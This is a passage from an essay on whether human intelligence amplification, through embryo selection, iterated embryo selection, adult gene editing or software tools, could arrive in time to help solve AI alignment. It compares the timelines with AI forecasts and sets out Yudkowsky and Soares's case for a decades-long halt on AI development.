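Shulman and Bostrom's figure corresponds to the top row. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* used data from 2016 and 2017 to estimate that common genetic variants could explain at least 33%, and put the upper bound at 9 points, which would require a perfect test of those variants. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) simulated selection with the tests then available and found that the best of ten embryos gained only about 2.5 points. Better tests have since raised the prospects, but all these figures are calculations, and none comes from testing children born from selected embryos. They also assume ten usable embryos, which many couples do not get.

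Small gains in average IQ can have larger effects among the most able, though they would not produce researchers more able than Einstein. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. That proportion would rise more than ninefold if the whole population gained 11.5 points, but only by about 70% if it gained 2.5 points. If just one birth in a hundred gained 11.5 points, the proportion would rise by about 8%.

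Supporters of intelligence amplification look to iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in its present form in 2009. Scientists would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and select again. Shulman and Bostrom allowed six months or less for each round, so several generations of selection would fit into a few years. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* says this could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations. For IQ, three standard deviations would be 45 points. The main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells, which researchers have done in mice. The children would also be less closely related to the couples who raised them, and scientists would need many donors to avoid inbreeding. The usual tests could not confirm a prediction of 45 points beforehand, because it would rest on combinations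 of genes that no living person has.

### Twenty-five years of growing up

A faster laboratory method does not make children grow up faster. If iterated selection becomes possible in 2035, which may be optimistic, and the people born through it start useful research at twenty-five, which is early for a hard theoretical subject, the first of them would start around 2060.

| Method | Selection begins | Birth | Starts research |
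|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among ordinary embryos | 2026 | 2027 | 2052 |
| Iterated selection, five rounds | 2035 | 2038 | 2063 |

Yudkowsky and Soares want a large number of such researchers to have years or decades to work on alignment. If they took ten years, they would finish in 2062 or 2073.

Forecasters expect AI much sooner. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) used a demanding definition and asked when such AI would arrive, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert answer was 2050, which is still before the first selected children would start work. These forecasts are uncertain, and if AI takes until the 2070s, amplification could arrive in time without any halt, but a plan that relies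 on this assumes that AI will arrive much later than forecast.

Editing the genes of adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2023 analysis arguing that this might enhance an adult's intelligence. But doctors would have to safely make a great many changes in the cells of a living brain, and some of the genes probably act only while the brain is forming.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the conclusion about timing. They write that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development", and that even researchers much smarter than Einstein probably could not make a superintelligence safe during an arms race. In their view, a halt to AI development has to come first, and it has to last for decades. Vinge expected competition to defeat any such ban, and OpenAI's suspension of its most advanced training in September 2026 lasted only eleven days.

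A long halt may also become harder to maintain, because as computers improve and theorists publish ideas, a project that once needed a conspicuous data centre may come to need much less. If Benson-Tilsen is right about Blue research, the amplified generation would accelerate this as its members grew up. He lists persuading nearly everyone not to build AI for a hundred years among the problems that nobody knows how to solve, and suggests that solving it may also require more intelligence. But the world would have to maintain the halt for the first few decades with the people it already has.

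Governments that could halt AI development for decades might wonder whether they needed amplification at all, since ordinary researchers would also have that time to study the problem. Yudkowsky says ordinary researchers would fail even with a century. Someone more optimistic about them has less reason to accept the ethical and medical risks of enhancement, but just as much reason to want the delay. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people who disagree about enhancement can still support the halt.

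### Faster amplification through software

Software avoids the biological delay because it can help adults immediately. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* said ChatGPT already let them take on more complicated programming projects. Millions of people could have a better tool within weeks of its release and could stop using it if it turned out badly.

But the most powerful tools of this kind are AI systems, so improving the amplifier usually means improving AI. Customers' payments fund the next model, and AI developers use the same tools to write their own software. In teams that paired a person with a chess program, the person also contributed less as the program improved. A company that set out only to amplify its customers' intelligence could therefore end up building the autonomous AI that amplification was supposed to prepare people for.

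A supporter could reply that the tools might at least help people solve alignment in time. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this. They argue that a system able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that those researchers could not check its answer. Their argument is most convincing if the AI has to produce the whole solution. It is weaker if a tool does many small tasks that people can check, such as finding an error in a proof, though such help may not give researchers the idea they are missing.

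Some software could amplify people without bringing autonomous AI closer. Engelbart's tools for arranging and connecting thoughts did not need a machine that could think, and during a halt on training stronger AI models, people could keep using existing ones. Yudkowsky and Soares would also allow carefully targeted AI for biotechnology, which might shorten the research needed for human enhancement, though people selected as embryos would still take just as long to grow up.
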